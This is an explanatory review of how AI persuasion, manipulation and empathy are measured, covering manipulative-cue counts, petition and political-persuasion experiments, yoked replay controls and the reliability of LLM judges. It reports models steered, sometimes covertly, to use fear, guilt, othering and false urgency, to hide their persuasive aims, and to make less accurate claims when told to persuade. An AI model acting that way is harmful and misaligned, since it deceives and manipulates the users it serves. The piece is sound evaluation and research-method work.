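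The differences between countries are harder to interpret. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. These comparisons combine the conditions within each country, so they measure how often people there changed their beliefs or acted, not how much the AI added. Suppose 40% of people in one country sign a petition after reading cards and 50% after talking to the AI, and the figures in another country are 20% and 30%. The AI adds 10 points in both countries, but the combined rates differ by 20 points.

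The materials also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while British participants considered high-speed rail, tax on private schools and facial recognition. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves on policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. This may reflect attitudes to petitions, advisers or small sums of money more than susceptibility to AI. The results are a good reason not to apply one country's rates to another. To show that the AI's influence differs between countries, an evaluator would have to measure its effect relative to the cards in each country and then compare those effects.

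### Counting manipulative replies

To measure propensity, the researchers consulted outside experts and chose eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate a danger or invent one
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which unfairly blames or disparages a group
- doubt in the environment, which undermines trust in the people, institutions or media around the person
- doubt in the person's own perception or memory
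- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An LLM judge then checked every reply from the public policy experiments for these manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had only a goal to pursue. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

The judge was reliable on clear examples, where it matched the experts' labels 94.8% of the time. It agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on difficult replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small further check, experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues find this encouraging, but the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15 after correction for chance. The exact rates therefore depend on how the judge treats borderline replies.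 The gap between the two conditions is more trustworthy because the same judge scored both.

The researchers also ran the policy conversations with simulated users, and the rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. They attribute this to differences between simulated and real users. Another possible reason is that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. When the model only had to help the simulated user decide, without arguing for a side, the rate was 1.9%. That rate is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 8.8%, which comes from a model with a hidden agenda.

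### Does propensity predict efficacy?

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict whether people change. In public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. But this result would be good evidence only if the experiment could have detected a difference of the expected size.

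The rates of strengthened belief were 56.2% under explicit steering and 55.1% under non-explicit steering. The difference is 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +6. To see what the cues might have added, suppose that every conversation had five replies and that each reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue. The share of people who met at least one cue would then be

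Explicit steering: 1 − 0.697⁵ = 84%

Non-explicit steering: 1 − 0.912⁵ = 37%

If meeting a cue made a person 10 percentage points more likely to strengthen their belief, the groups would differ by 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 points. This is within the confidence interval, so cues could have had a substantial effect that the experiment did not detect. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference around these rates, and this comparison had fewer than 700.

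Explicit steering did at least as well as non-explicit steering on all 12 outcomes across the three subjects. It did significantly better on three: strengthened belief in finance and both belief measures in health. The outcomes are not independent, since each person contributed to several, but the pattern suggests that explicit steering had some additional effect. But nobody counted the cues in finance or health, so the study can't show whether they were responsible. The two system prompts also differed in other ways, such as the instruction not to deceive.

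The researchers' other evidence comes from comparing individual conversations. People were less likely to change in the model's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs if it had used othering or cast doubt on their environment. But the researchers did not assign these cues at random, so the model may appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting.

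An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 people are receptive and 100 are resistant. Without an appeal to fear, 60% of the receptive people and 20% of the resistant ones would change their minds. The appeal raises the chance by 5 percentage points in both groups, but the model uses it on 20 receptive people and 80 resistant ones.

| | Receptive people who change | Resistant people who change | Overall |
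|---|---|---|---|
| Met an appeal to fear | 13 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 33% |
| Did not meet one | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52% |

The appeal helps with everyone, yet the people who met it changed their minds 19 points less often.

The correlations are uncertain for other reasons too. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations, and one or two would pass the usual significance test by chance. The researchers did not correct for this, although they described the analysis as exploratory. Mistakes by the judge would also tend to hide any real relationship.

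Assigning tactics at random gives clearer evidence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions. In their second study, they randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. One aimed to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and another asked people to imagine regretting that they had not acted. Both increased signing more than a strategy based on facts about the issue did, though the differences between strategies were small. Neither is the same as exaggerating a danger or making someone feel guilty, but the results are a reason to doubt that emotional appeals generally put people off.

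An evaluator choosing between models will also want to know whether models that use more cues change more minds. A study of one model can't answer this. The evaluator would have to give several models the same prompts and measure propensity and efficacy for each. For now, developers should measure the two separately, because nobody has shown that cue counts can replace experiments with people. But Akbulut and colleagues have not shown that propensity and efficacy are unrelated.

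### Persuasion that is not manipulation

The researchers call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy because it counts every change in the direction the model was steering, whatever caused it. Comparing the two AI groups shows roughly how much the instruction to manipulate added. In finance, explicit steering strengthened beliefs 32 points more often than the cards did, and non-explicit steering 25 points more often, so the instruction added about 7 points.

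It is debatable whether the 25 points count as manipulation. The model hid its goal, and the researchers' own definition of rational persuasion requires the goal to be open. But the researchers suggest that people may also have learned more from asking questions than from reading cards. It is also unclear whether anyone ended up worse off, because moving pretend money between a risky fund and a safe one is not obviously a mistake. The trial with 233 people had an advantage here because its scenarios included options that were harmful to the person choosing.

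The best evidence on what makes chatbots persuasive comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 19 models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. They measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group that did not.

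Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Differences in later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

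The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, so a chatbot can change many minds without using fear, guilt or false urgency. But when prompted to use information, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. Misrepresenting facts can be manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but none of their eight cues covers ordinary false claims, so counting those cues could miss a model that misleads people with many confident errors.

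Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims are probably a by-product of using more information rather than what persuades people. Their evidence is that one model became no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Facts may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In the petition experiments, conversations with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations about a neutral topic. The strategy based on facts about the issue was the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. Across the conditions in each study, the effects on support and signing were only weakly correlated (0.05 and 0.18).

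Those correlations are uncertain because they come from only 15 conditions in the first study and eight in the second, so a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. An evaluator who measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that gets supporters to act.

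This may also help explain why behaviour changed so little in the DeepMind study, where the policy prompts told the model to persuade people of a view rather than to get them to sign anything. The control also matters, because the cards gave people a reason to sign and a chat about a neutral topic does not.

### The ethics of manipulating people in an experiment

Researchers who want to measure the effects of manipulation have to expose people to it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, an article from the University of Melbourne, criticises a research team that tested AI persuasion on users of a Reddit forum without their consent. Informed consent is a basic requirement of the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. The article points out that OpenAI ran a similar study based on the same forum but recruited testers to evaluate the posts.

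People who know that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them can guard against it, so full disclosure in advance would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Researchers usually recruit people for a study, mislead them about part of it and explain everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, the supplements and the non-profits. They also told participants that a simulation based on past market data would decide what happened to any bonus they staked, but never ran one. At the end, everyone watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

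A debriefing can correct false beliefs about a made-up supplement fairly easily. It may work less well for an opinion about a real policy, because the person may have accepted some of the arguments and forgotten where they came from. An evaluator can ask for people's opinions after the debriefing and again weeks later to see whether the change in opinion has worn off.

The measures that protected people also make the results less realistic. Nobody had used the invented products before. In the policy experiments, people were kept in the browser window to stop them discovering that the non-profits did not exist, so they also could not check what the model said. Someone who sees a suspicious claim at home can search for it or ask a friend, so these experiments may overstate how much a chatbot influences people in everyday life.

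The stakes were a few dollars at most. A person deciding what to do with their savings might be more careful. But someone who is ill or in debt might be easier to manipulate than a crowdworker with a small bonus at stake, and researchers have good reason not to test this. The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. King says DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

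Using real actions solves part of the problem. People in the petition experiments entered their name and email address on a real petition, which is better evidence of behaviour than a donation to a non-profit that does not exist. But the models were instructed to hide that they were trying to persuade, so some people signed partly because a chatbot had covertly persuaded them. The researchers debriefed them only afterwards. To limit the possible harm, the researchers chose established organisations and a low-stakes action. They warn that the results may not apply to decisions with more at stake, such as whether to get vaccinated.

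Low stakes also limit what such experiments can contribute to regulation. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a chatbot can. DeepMind already uses this kind of experiment in its safety framework, but anyone who applies the results to serious harm has to extrapolate from small bonuses and invented products. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

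## Checking whether the live exchange makes the difference

In the DeepMind study, the AI changed more minds about policies and investments than a set of cards did. The AI may have made better arguments than the cards, or responding to the person may have made it more persuasive. To find out, an evaluator needs a control that keeps the partner's behaviour but removes its contingency, meaning its dependence on what the person has just done.

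The classic test is to record one live exchange and replay the partner's side to somebody else. Suppose Ann discusses a policy with a chatbot, and Ben types his own messages but receives the replies that the chatbot wrote to Ann. Psychologists call this yoking, because it ties each person in the replay group to one in the live group. Across many pairs, both groups receive the same words, but only the live group receives replies to what they wrote. If both groups change equally, the words were enough to produce the change without a live exchange.

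### Infants and replayed mothers

In 1985, Murray and Trevarthen tested whether infants aged six to 12 weeks take an active part in "conversation" with their mothers, or whether, as some psychologists had thought, the mother merely times her behaviour to fit the baby's random movements. Mother and baby sat in separate rooms and saw each other live on video. The researchers then showed the baby a recording of the mother from a little earlier. Her smiles and voice were the same as before, but they no longer fitted what the baby was doing. The babies looked at her less and showed less positive emotion.

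In another test, the still-face task, the mother stops responding and looks at the baby with a neutral expression. Babies react reliably to this from two months, according to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*. But a blank face may distress a baby for reasons unrelated to contingency, as Braarud and Stormark (2008) point out in *Sosiale ferdigheter hos små spedbarn*, a Norwegian review of this research. A replay avoids this problem because the mother's face stays lively.

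But the replay came after the live phase, so the babies may just have been tired. Hains and Muir (1996) checked this with five-month-olds. One group saw the mother live, then replayed, then live again, and a control group saw her live all three times. Both groups lost interest at the same rate, and the replay group did not regain interest when the mother came back live. Rochat and colleagues (1998) gave every phase a fixed length and also found that infants of two to four months did not distinguish live from replay.

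Nadel and colleagues (1999) did replicate the original result. Their babies also re-engaged when the live mother returned, which tiredness can't explain. Braarud and Stormark then ran a longer version in Bergen with 13 infants aged two to four months. They waited until mother and baby had clear eye contact, then alternated three live phases with two replays. The babies preferred looking at their mother to looking elsewhere in every live phase, but not in either replay. In one replay, the baby saw the mother live while she watched a recording of the baby, so her responses no longer fitted what the baby was doing. The babies still lost their preference for her.

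In a larger study of 45 infants, only the calmer half showed this pattern. Braarud and Stormark think Hains and Muir's babies were too old, and that Rochat's team may have started the replay before mother and baby had a real exchange going. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. The Bergen team also sorted the babies by how upset they were over the whole session, replays included, so some babies may have been put in the upset half because the replay had bothered them.

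Sensitivity to contingency also doesn't require a partner. In *Facing the perfect contingency* (Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues, 2007), nine-week-olds responded differently to live and replayed video of themselves.

### A listener that nods at the right moment

The double-video method needs a human to supply the live behaviour, because only a human can react flexibly enough to a baby. With adults, a simple computer agent can supply it. In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), people watched a video about sexual harassment at work and retold it to an animated character, which they believed showed the movements of a human listener.

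For one group, software analysed the speaker's voice and head movements and made the character nod or shift posture at suitable moments. A second group saw a replay of the nods an earlier speaker had received. For a third group, the character copied the head movements of a real listener. A fourth group spoke to a listener face to face. Each group had 20 to 24 speakers, who afterwards rated their rapport with the listener from 0 to 8. The researchers also counted pause fillers such as "um".

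| | Responsive agent | Replayed nods | Human-driven character | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport rating | 5.04 | 4.79 | 4.46 | 5.53 |
| Pause fillers per minute | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Across the full groups, the responsive agent and the replay did not differ significantly on any measure. The evidence that contingency mattered comes from a smaller analysis of 12 matched pairs, in which both speakers had received the same nods. Ratings of rapport did not differ there either, but people who spoke to the replay stumbled more often and used an average of 15.8 pause fillers, compared with 8.0 among those who spoke to the responsive agent.

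Gratch and colleagues conclude that contingency matters, and that people's speech can reveal effects they do not report. The speech data are less clear than this suggests, because people also said 53% more words to the replay, so some of the extra fillers came from talking longer. The averages work out to 3.4 fillers per 100 words for the replay and 2.7 for the responsive agent. In earlier studies, the same team had treated a higher count of meaningful words as a sign of engagement, which would make the replay the better listener here. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the study had a dozen pairs and many possible measures.

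Earlier experiments with the same kind of control had also produced conflicting results. Bailenson and Yee found that a virtual character was more persuasive when it mirrored the listener's head movements with a four-second delay, while Burleson found no significant effect of similar mirroring.

### What robot researchers learned about measurement

The human-driven character did worst on rapport, although a real person was moving its head. Gratch and colleagues suggest this was because listeners often responded with facial expressions, which the equipment did not transmit. The result is a reason for caution about Wizard of Oz studies, a common method in human-robot interaction in which a hidden operator controls a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. The method lets researchers test a behaviour before anyone can automate it, and an operator can break contingency by following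 a fixed script. But the results depend on the operator's skill and on how much of that skill the robot can express, so human control doesn't necessarily show the best a machine could do. The same applies when a person secretly types a chatbot's replies.

Researchers often measure people's responses with a questionnaire. The best known, Godspeed, has 24 pairs of opposites, such as fake–natural, grouped into five scales: anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. One pair, artificial–lifelike, appears in two of the scales, and people who like a robot tend to rate it higher on the other scales too. Only two pairs, inert–interactive and apathetic–responsive, directly concern contingency, and researchers normally average them into the animacy score (how alive the robot seems), so an evaluator could easily miss an effect of contingency.

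Behaviour, such as how close people stand, how long they stay or what they agree to do, is harder to fake. But it can be ambiguous, as with the word counts, so researchers should decide beforehand which direction counts as better. They should also check that participants noticed the difference between conditions. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), people talked to an empathetic or unempathetic robot or chatbot, rated its empathy and said how many hours they would volunteer. Average empathy scores ranged from 24.1 to 25.7 across the four groups, and the unempathetic versions scored slightly higher. Neither the robot's body nor the empathetic tone had a clear effect on volunteering. The researchers suspect that the empathetic cues were too subtle, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether empathy works.

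Many robot studies also remove a behaviour completely instead of changing its timing. Lim and Yalçin describe the Sensitive Artificial Listener, a system that gave facial and spoken feedback. Users preferred it to a version with an expressionless face and voice. Like the still-face task, this comparison shows that expression matters, but not whether it has to be a response to the user.

Novelty is another problem. People are often curious about a robot they have never met, and their interest fades with further encounters. If everyone gets the live version first and the replay later, fading interest can be mistaken for an effect of contingency, just as tiredness could be in the infants. Randomising the order helps, and so does adding a group that gets the live version throughout.

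### A conversation or a message

With chatbots, the easiest comparison is between a conversation and a text that argues for the same thing. The largest such test is in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion, where some people read a 200-word message written by the AI instead of talking to it. The researchers conclude that conversation is substantially more persuasive. It changed opinions by 2.94 points more than the message for GPT-4o and 3.60 points more for GPT-4.5.

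In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory describe it and give their evidence. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory in a conversation, argued against it in a single message, or chatted about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. They conclude that a large effect does not require dialogue, though dialogue may add something.

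The numbers agree better than the conclusions. The table gives each effect relative to a control group, with the political figures worked out from the published differences:

| | Conversation | One message | Share kept by the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on politics | 10.1 points | 7.2 points | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 on politics | 10.5 points | 6.9 points | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 on conspiracy theories | 13.1 points | 10.3 points | 79% |

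The uncertainty range for the last figure is 58% to 101%, which includes the other two. In all three cases, one message had roughly two thirds or more of the effect of a conversation.

Neither study isolates contingency, though. The political conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people in them probably read far more than 200 words. Across their prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the conversation with GPT-4o would need about ten more claims than the message to explain the whole gap. The average conversation in the study had only 5.6 claims, which suggests that something besides the number of claims contributed to the gap. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o may have made more claims than average and the rate is only an association.

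In the conspiracy study, the single message was a reply to what the person had written. The study therefore compares one reply with several, and doesn't show what would happen if the person got no reply. In a companion experiment with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues changed other features of the conversation. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Presenting the exchange as a debate, or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, made no detectable difference, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 to 7 points.

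A text that ignores the reader's own reasons would make a better contrast. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes close to this. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, people who suspected a plot had a five-turn conversation with an AI, read a fact sheet, or discussed something irrelevant. Belief in a plot was 0.38 standard deviations lower after the conversation than in the other two groups combined. Because those groups were combined, the figure doesn't show how much better the conversation worked than the fact sheet.

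*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that a static text was about as effective as a live conversation at changing opinions. However, people became more certain of their views after engaging with the AI, particularly in live conversation, whether or not they had changed their minds. An evaluator who measured only opinions would miss this increase in certainty.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that kept the arguments the same across formats. It gave 43 people five arguments for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. Of those who chatted, 79% said that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. Each of these groups had 14 people, so the difference is seven people. In both groups, 29% reported a stronger intention to act. The game's players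 felt that they had learned less than the essay's readers, but they scored higher on a quiz the next day.

Part of the advantage of responding to a person is that the chatbot can choose facts that answer their objections. If the evaluator forces both versions to use the same facts, the comparison leaves this part out. Yoking keeps it in, because Ben gets the facts that the chatbot chose to answer Ann's objections rather than his own.

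### Replaying words

A nod fits almost anything a speaker says, but a chatbot's replies to Ann will soon make no sense to Ben. If Ben mentions his job and gets a reply consoling him about a divorce, he will think the chatbot is broken. The experiment then measures his reaction to nonsense, much as the still-face task may measure distress.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by controlling the structure of the exchange. It used a procedure in which two strangers take turns answering the same questions, some of them very personal. All 492 participants were German students who believed their partner was answering live. Six people and an AI playing six fictional students had actually written the partners' answers in advance, without seeing what the participants wrote. Random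 waits of three to ten seconds made the exchange seem live.

People still came to feel closer to their partner, by about one point on a nine-point scale. This happened whether the answers came from humans or the AI, and also when people knew or believed that their partner was an AI. So some closeness can grow when the partner isn't responding. The study had no live group, so it didn't measure how much more closeness a responsive partner would have added.

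The experiment also shows how easily one-way influence can be mistaken for mutual adjustment. In the personal conversations, people revealed more about themselves when their partner's answers revealed more (a correlation of 0.18). In a live chat, an evaluator might take this as evidence that each side was encouraging the other to reveal more. Here the partner's answers were fixed, so any influence went from the partner to the participant.

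Live chats have given different results. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva with 321 Italians. People felt closer to a chatbot when it was instructed to be warm, and the more they revealed about themselves, the more responsive they found it and the closer they felt. But people's sense of being understood doesn't measure whether the chatbot actually responded to what they said. A warm chatbot also uses different words from a factual one, and neither experiment showed the warm chatbot's words to other people to test whether the words alone had the same effect.

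An evaluator could separate the effect of live replies from the effect of believing they are live by varying both. Some people would receive live replies and others a replay. The evaluator would tell half of each group that a partner is answering them, and the other half that the replies were written earlier. This works best in a structured exchange like Kleinert's, since nobody would believe that a chatbot had written its answer to an unexpected question in advance.

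For freer conversations there are other ways to keep a replay coherent:

- Replace only one reply. The conversation is live up to, say, the fourth turn, when the person receives a reply that the model wrote to someone in a similar position. The evaluator then measures the effect immediately.
- Match people before the conversation starts. If Ben's opening message closely resembles Ann's, her replies will suit him for longer. The evaluator should find a match for everyone first and only then decide at random who gets the live version. Dropping incoherent replays afterwards would leave an unusual group of people.
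- Turn the live conversation into an essay. Ben reads all the arguments that Ann received, at about the same length, with nothing that pretends to answer him.

In each case, people outside the exchange should rate how much sense the replies make to the person receiving them. If the replay scores much lower than the live version, researchers can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the loss of contingency or from the lower quality of the replies.

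### Removing the user from the model's view

An evaluator can also break contingency on the model's side by withholding information about the user from the model. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest. Some of their models received the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and others were trained on personal details such as age and political party. The average gain was small, and no method in any of their experiments added more than one point. But every model could still read the conversation, so the experiments measured only the value of having information about the person beforehand.

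The evaluator could go further and show the model only the user's latest message, so that it can respond to that message but not build on anything earlier. The model will then often repeat itself or ask for something the user has already told it, which brings back the problem of quality. For a chatbot that keeps notes on its users, a better control is to swap in another user's notes of the same length. The model then has as much to read, but none of it is about the person it is talking to. The evaluator must also remove from both versions any details that would reveal the swap, such as the wrong name.

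### What each result would show

| Result | Where the trait resides |
|---|---|
| A general text works as well as a live conversation | The effect comes from the content. It is still an effect on people, but the evaluator can measure it by showing them the model's text. |
| One reply to the person works as well as a conversation, and better than a reply to someone else | The effect depends on how well the reply fits the person. A static test with real users' opening messages can capture the model's part. |
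| A live conversation works better than an equally coherent replay | The effect depends on the two sides responding to each other, so the evaluator has to test the pair. |
| A replay works better than a live conversation | The model weakens its own effect by responding, for instance by giving way to objections. |
| The same words work better when people think the partner is live | Part of the effect comes from what the person believes about the partner. |
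| The model behaves differently without the user's history | The behaviour is a disposition of the model that depends on what the user has told it. |

Even a clear advantage for the live version would not prove that the trait is a joint process, because the exchange might only be a condition that brings out the effect.

A finding of no difference is the hardest to interpret, because the live exchange usually contributes only part of the total effect. The number of people an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect. If the live exchange accounts for a fifth of the total effect, detecting that fifth takes about 25 times as many people as detecting the whole. Costello and colleagues had about 350 people in each of the two groups they compared, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points between conversation and message. They observed a gap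 of 2.8 points, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require more than 900 people in each group.

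## Choosing who judges: the case of empathy

In any test design, the choice of who rates the conversation can change the result. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with an AI sales agent, an LLM judge's ratings showed that transparency made the agent more truthful with real people, but those people's own ratings showed the opposite. To measure empathy, an evaluator can ask the person in the conversation, an onlooker who reads the transcript, or an LLM judge.

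| Rater | Can judge directly | Has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the conversation | Whether they felt understood | Whether the reply was good for them, and how the chatbot treats other people |
| An onlooker | What the text contains, and how it compares with other replies | What the person wanted and felt |
| An LLM judge | The same as an onlooker, for thousands of transcripts | The same as an onlooker |

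Perceived empathy is how well the person in the conversation thinks the system understood and responded to them, so only that person can report it. Onlookers and LLM judges instead rate how understanding and caring the words seem to a reader, which could be called expressed empathy. An evaluator can use their ratings to measure perceived empathy only if those ratings agree with the person's own.

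### Ratings from the people in the conversation

The most detailed set of participants' ratings is *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025). For about four weeks, employees of a large technology company brought a chatbot their own tasks and problems, which ranged from writing an email to coping with a distressing situation. The 109 people who finished the study held 695 conversations, with about ten chatbot replies in each.

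The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four chatbots, without telling them which. Two ran on GPT-4, one of them with a system prompt that encouraged empathy. The third ran on Llama 2. The fourth ran on GPT-3.5, with an extra step that picked out the user's intentions and details worth remembering. These models are long out of date, so the study is useful for its findings about measurement, not as a guide to how empathic chatbots are now.

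After each conversation, people went back through the chatbot's replies and rated each one from "very poor" to "very good", both overall and on seven dimensions:

- **Affective understanding:** recognising my feelings
- **Cognitive understanding:** recognising my point of view and goals
- **Response appropriateness:** adapting to my experiences, including when to give advice
- **Prosocial expression:** showing concern and a wish to help
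- **Interest:** showing curiosity about my experiences
- **Contextual understanding:** taking my circumstances into account
- **Relational continuity:** remembering and using what I said before

They could also mark empathy as not applicable, and did so for more than half the replies. An onlooker or LLM judge who scores every reply for empathy would therefore score many replies where the person thought empathy did not apply.

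The seven ratings were so closely correlated that they almost formed a single scale (Cronbach's α, which approaches 1 when items all measure the same thing, was 0.96). Only 8.4% of the fully rated replies were poor on one dimension and good on another. Suh and colleagues recommend measuring the dimensions separately, and people do describe different failings in their comments, but an evaluator who needs a short questionnaire would lose little information by asking fewer questions.

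Topic affected how much empathy people wanted more than it affected their final ratings. People with a personal problem wanted 0.68 points more empathy, on a three-point scale, than those with an information task. But neither the topic, the amount of empathy people wanted, nor how empathic they were themselves significantly predicted their final rating. People who trusted AI more gave higher ratings, and those more interested in using it every day gave lower ones. However, the analysis included twenty terms for personal characteristics, so chance alone would produce about one such result. The choice of chatbot had a clearer effect. GPT-4 with the empathy prompt scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other three on the five-point scale.

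### The effect of one poor reply

When a person rated at least one reply as poor on any dimension, their overall empathy rating for the conversation was 0.66 points lower, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the person's characteristics. This was the largest effect in the study. Suh and colleagues conclude that a momentary breakdown can damage a person's view of the whole conversation.

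Some of the drop is expected, because a poor reply is part of the conversation that the person is rating. People rated empathy in about 4.6 replies per conversation. If their final rating were the average of these, changing one reply from 4 to 2 would lower it by 2 / 4.6 = 0.43 points. The observed drop is larger, which fits the researchers' conclusion, but some of these conversations contained several poor replies. Conversations with poor replies were also longer, at 11.7 replies compared with 9.5, so there were more chances for something to go wrong.

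People rated the replies only after the conversation ended, so someone who came away annoyed may have marked down both a particular reply and the whole conversation. To test whether one poor reply lowers the final ratings, an evaluator could insert one at random into some live conversations and compare the ratings with those of people given an ordinary reply at the same point.

### How well an LLM judge predicts these ratings

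Suh and colleagues also tested whether a model could work out people's ratings from the transcripts. They gave GPT-4o the definitions of the seven dimensions and the 672 conversations they could fully anonymise. The Spearman correlation between its rating of each conversation and the average of the person's own ratings was 0.369. When both ratings were rounded to the nearest of the five levels, GPT-4o matched the person 48.7% of the time.

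They call the result encouraging, and random guessing among five levels would indeed be right only 20% of the time. But people's ratings were very uneven:

| Rating | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Very poor | 5 |
| Poor | 15 |
| Neutral | 48 |
| Good | 290 |
| Very good | 314 |

A judge that always answered "very good" would match the person's rating exactly in 314 of 672 cases, or 46.7%. The researchers report this baseline, which GPT-4o beat by two percentage points. But a judge that always answered "good" would come within one level of the person's rating 97.0% of the time, more often than GPT-4o, whose 96.0% the researchers describe as a strong result.

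The correlation is the fairer measure here, since a constant answer has a correlation of zero. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.369 shows that it had picked up something about which conversations people preferred, but far too little to replace their ratings. The test is also weak evidence of whether it could detect failures, because only 20 conversations were rated poor or worse.

A newer model might do better, but people based their ratings partly on things that were not in the transcript. One person typed "simple steps to adopt" and received advice about adopting a child, when they wanted to adopt better leadership habits. They also complained that the chatbot had not provided videos, which they had never asked for. Another user felt overwhelmed by a list of seven suggestions and received an apology and a list of three. The user rated this reply as poor and called its empathy superficial, though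 an onlooker might think the chatbot had listened.

### Onlookers and the AI advantage

Much of the evidence that AI is more empathic than people comes from ratings by onlookers. The APS Observer's *Teaching* column, which summarises a 2026 review of 23 studies, reports that in the most common design, researchers collect replies to written descriptions of a problem and have a separate group of people rate them.

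*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers. The chatbots scored higher for empathy in 13 of them. Across the 13 studies with usable data, ChatGPT's advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. In all 15 studies, the raters were observers who had neither asked nor answered the questions. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question about how empathetic the reply was.

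Using better human writers doesn't remove the advantage. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained volunteers from a crisis helpline. Onlookers rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones it had written. However, the volunteers normally help people by telephone. Here they could write only one reply, so they had no chance to ask a question and respond to the answer.

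A reply written in one go may also favour a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest that models score well because they have learned a popular template, with tactics such as validating feelings and paraphrasing. An onlooker may find one such reply considerate, but someone who receives the same pattern ten times in a conversation may find it mechanical, which a study of single replies can't detect.

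These studies support the claim that AI can write text that readers find more empathic than text by busy professionals or even trained volunteers. Researchers would have to ask patients whether they feel better understood by a chatbot before claiming that they do.

### The same words under another name

Ratings of empathy also depend on who the reader thinks wrote the words. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people believed wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation from their own lives and received a reply from an AI or a person. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the AI and the person.

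Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar label effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some recipients a person had written theirs. Those recipients rated the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Their ratings fell if they suspected the supposed human had used AI.

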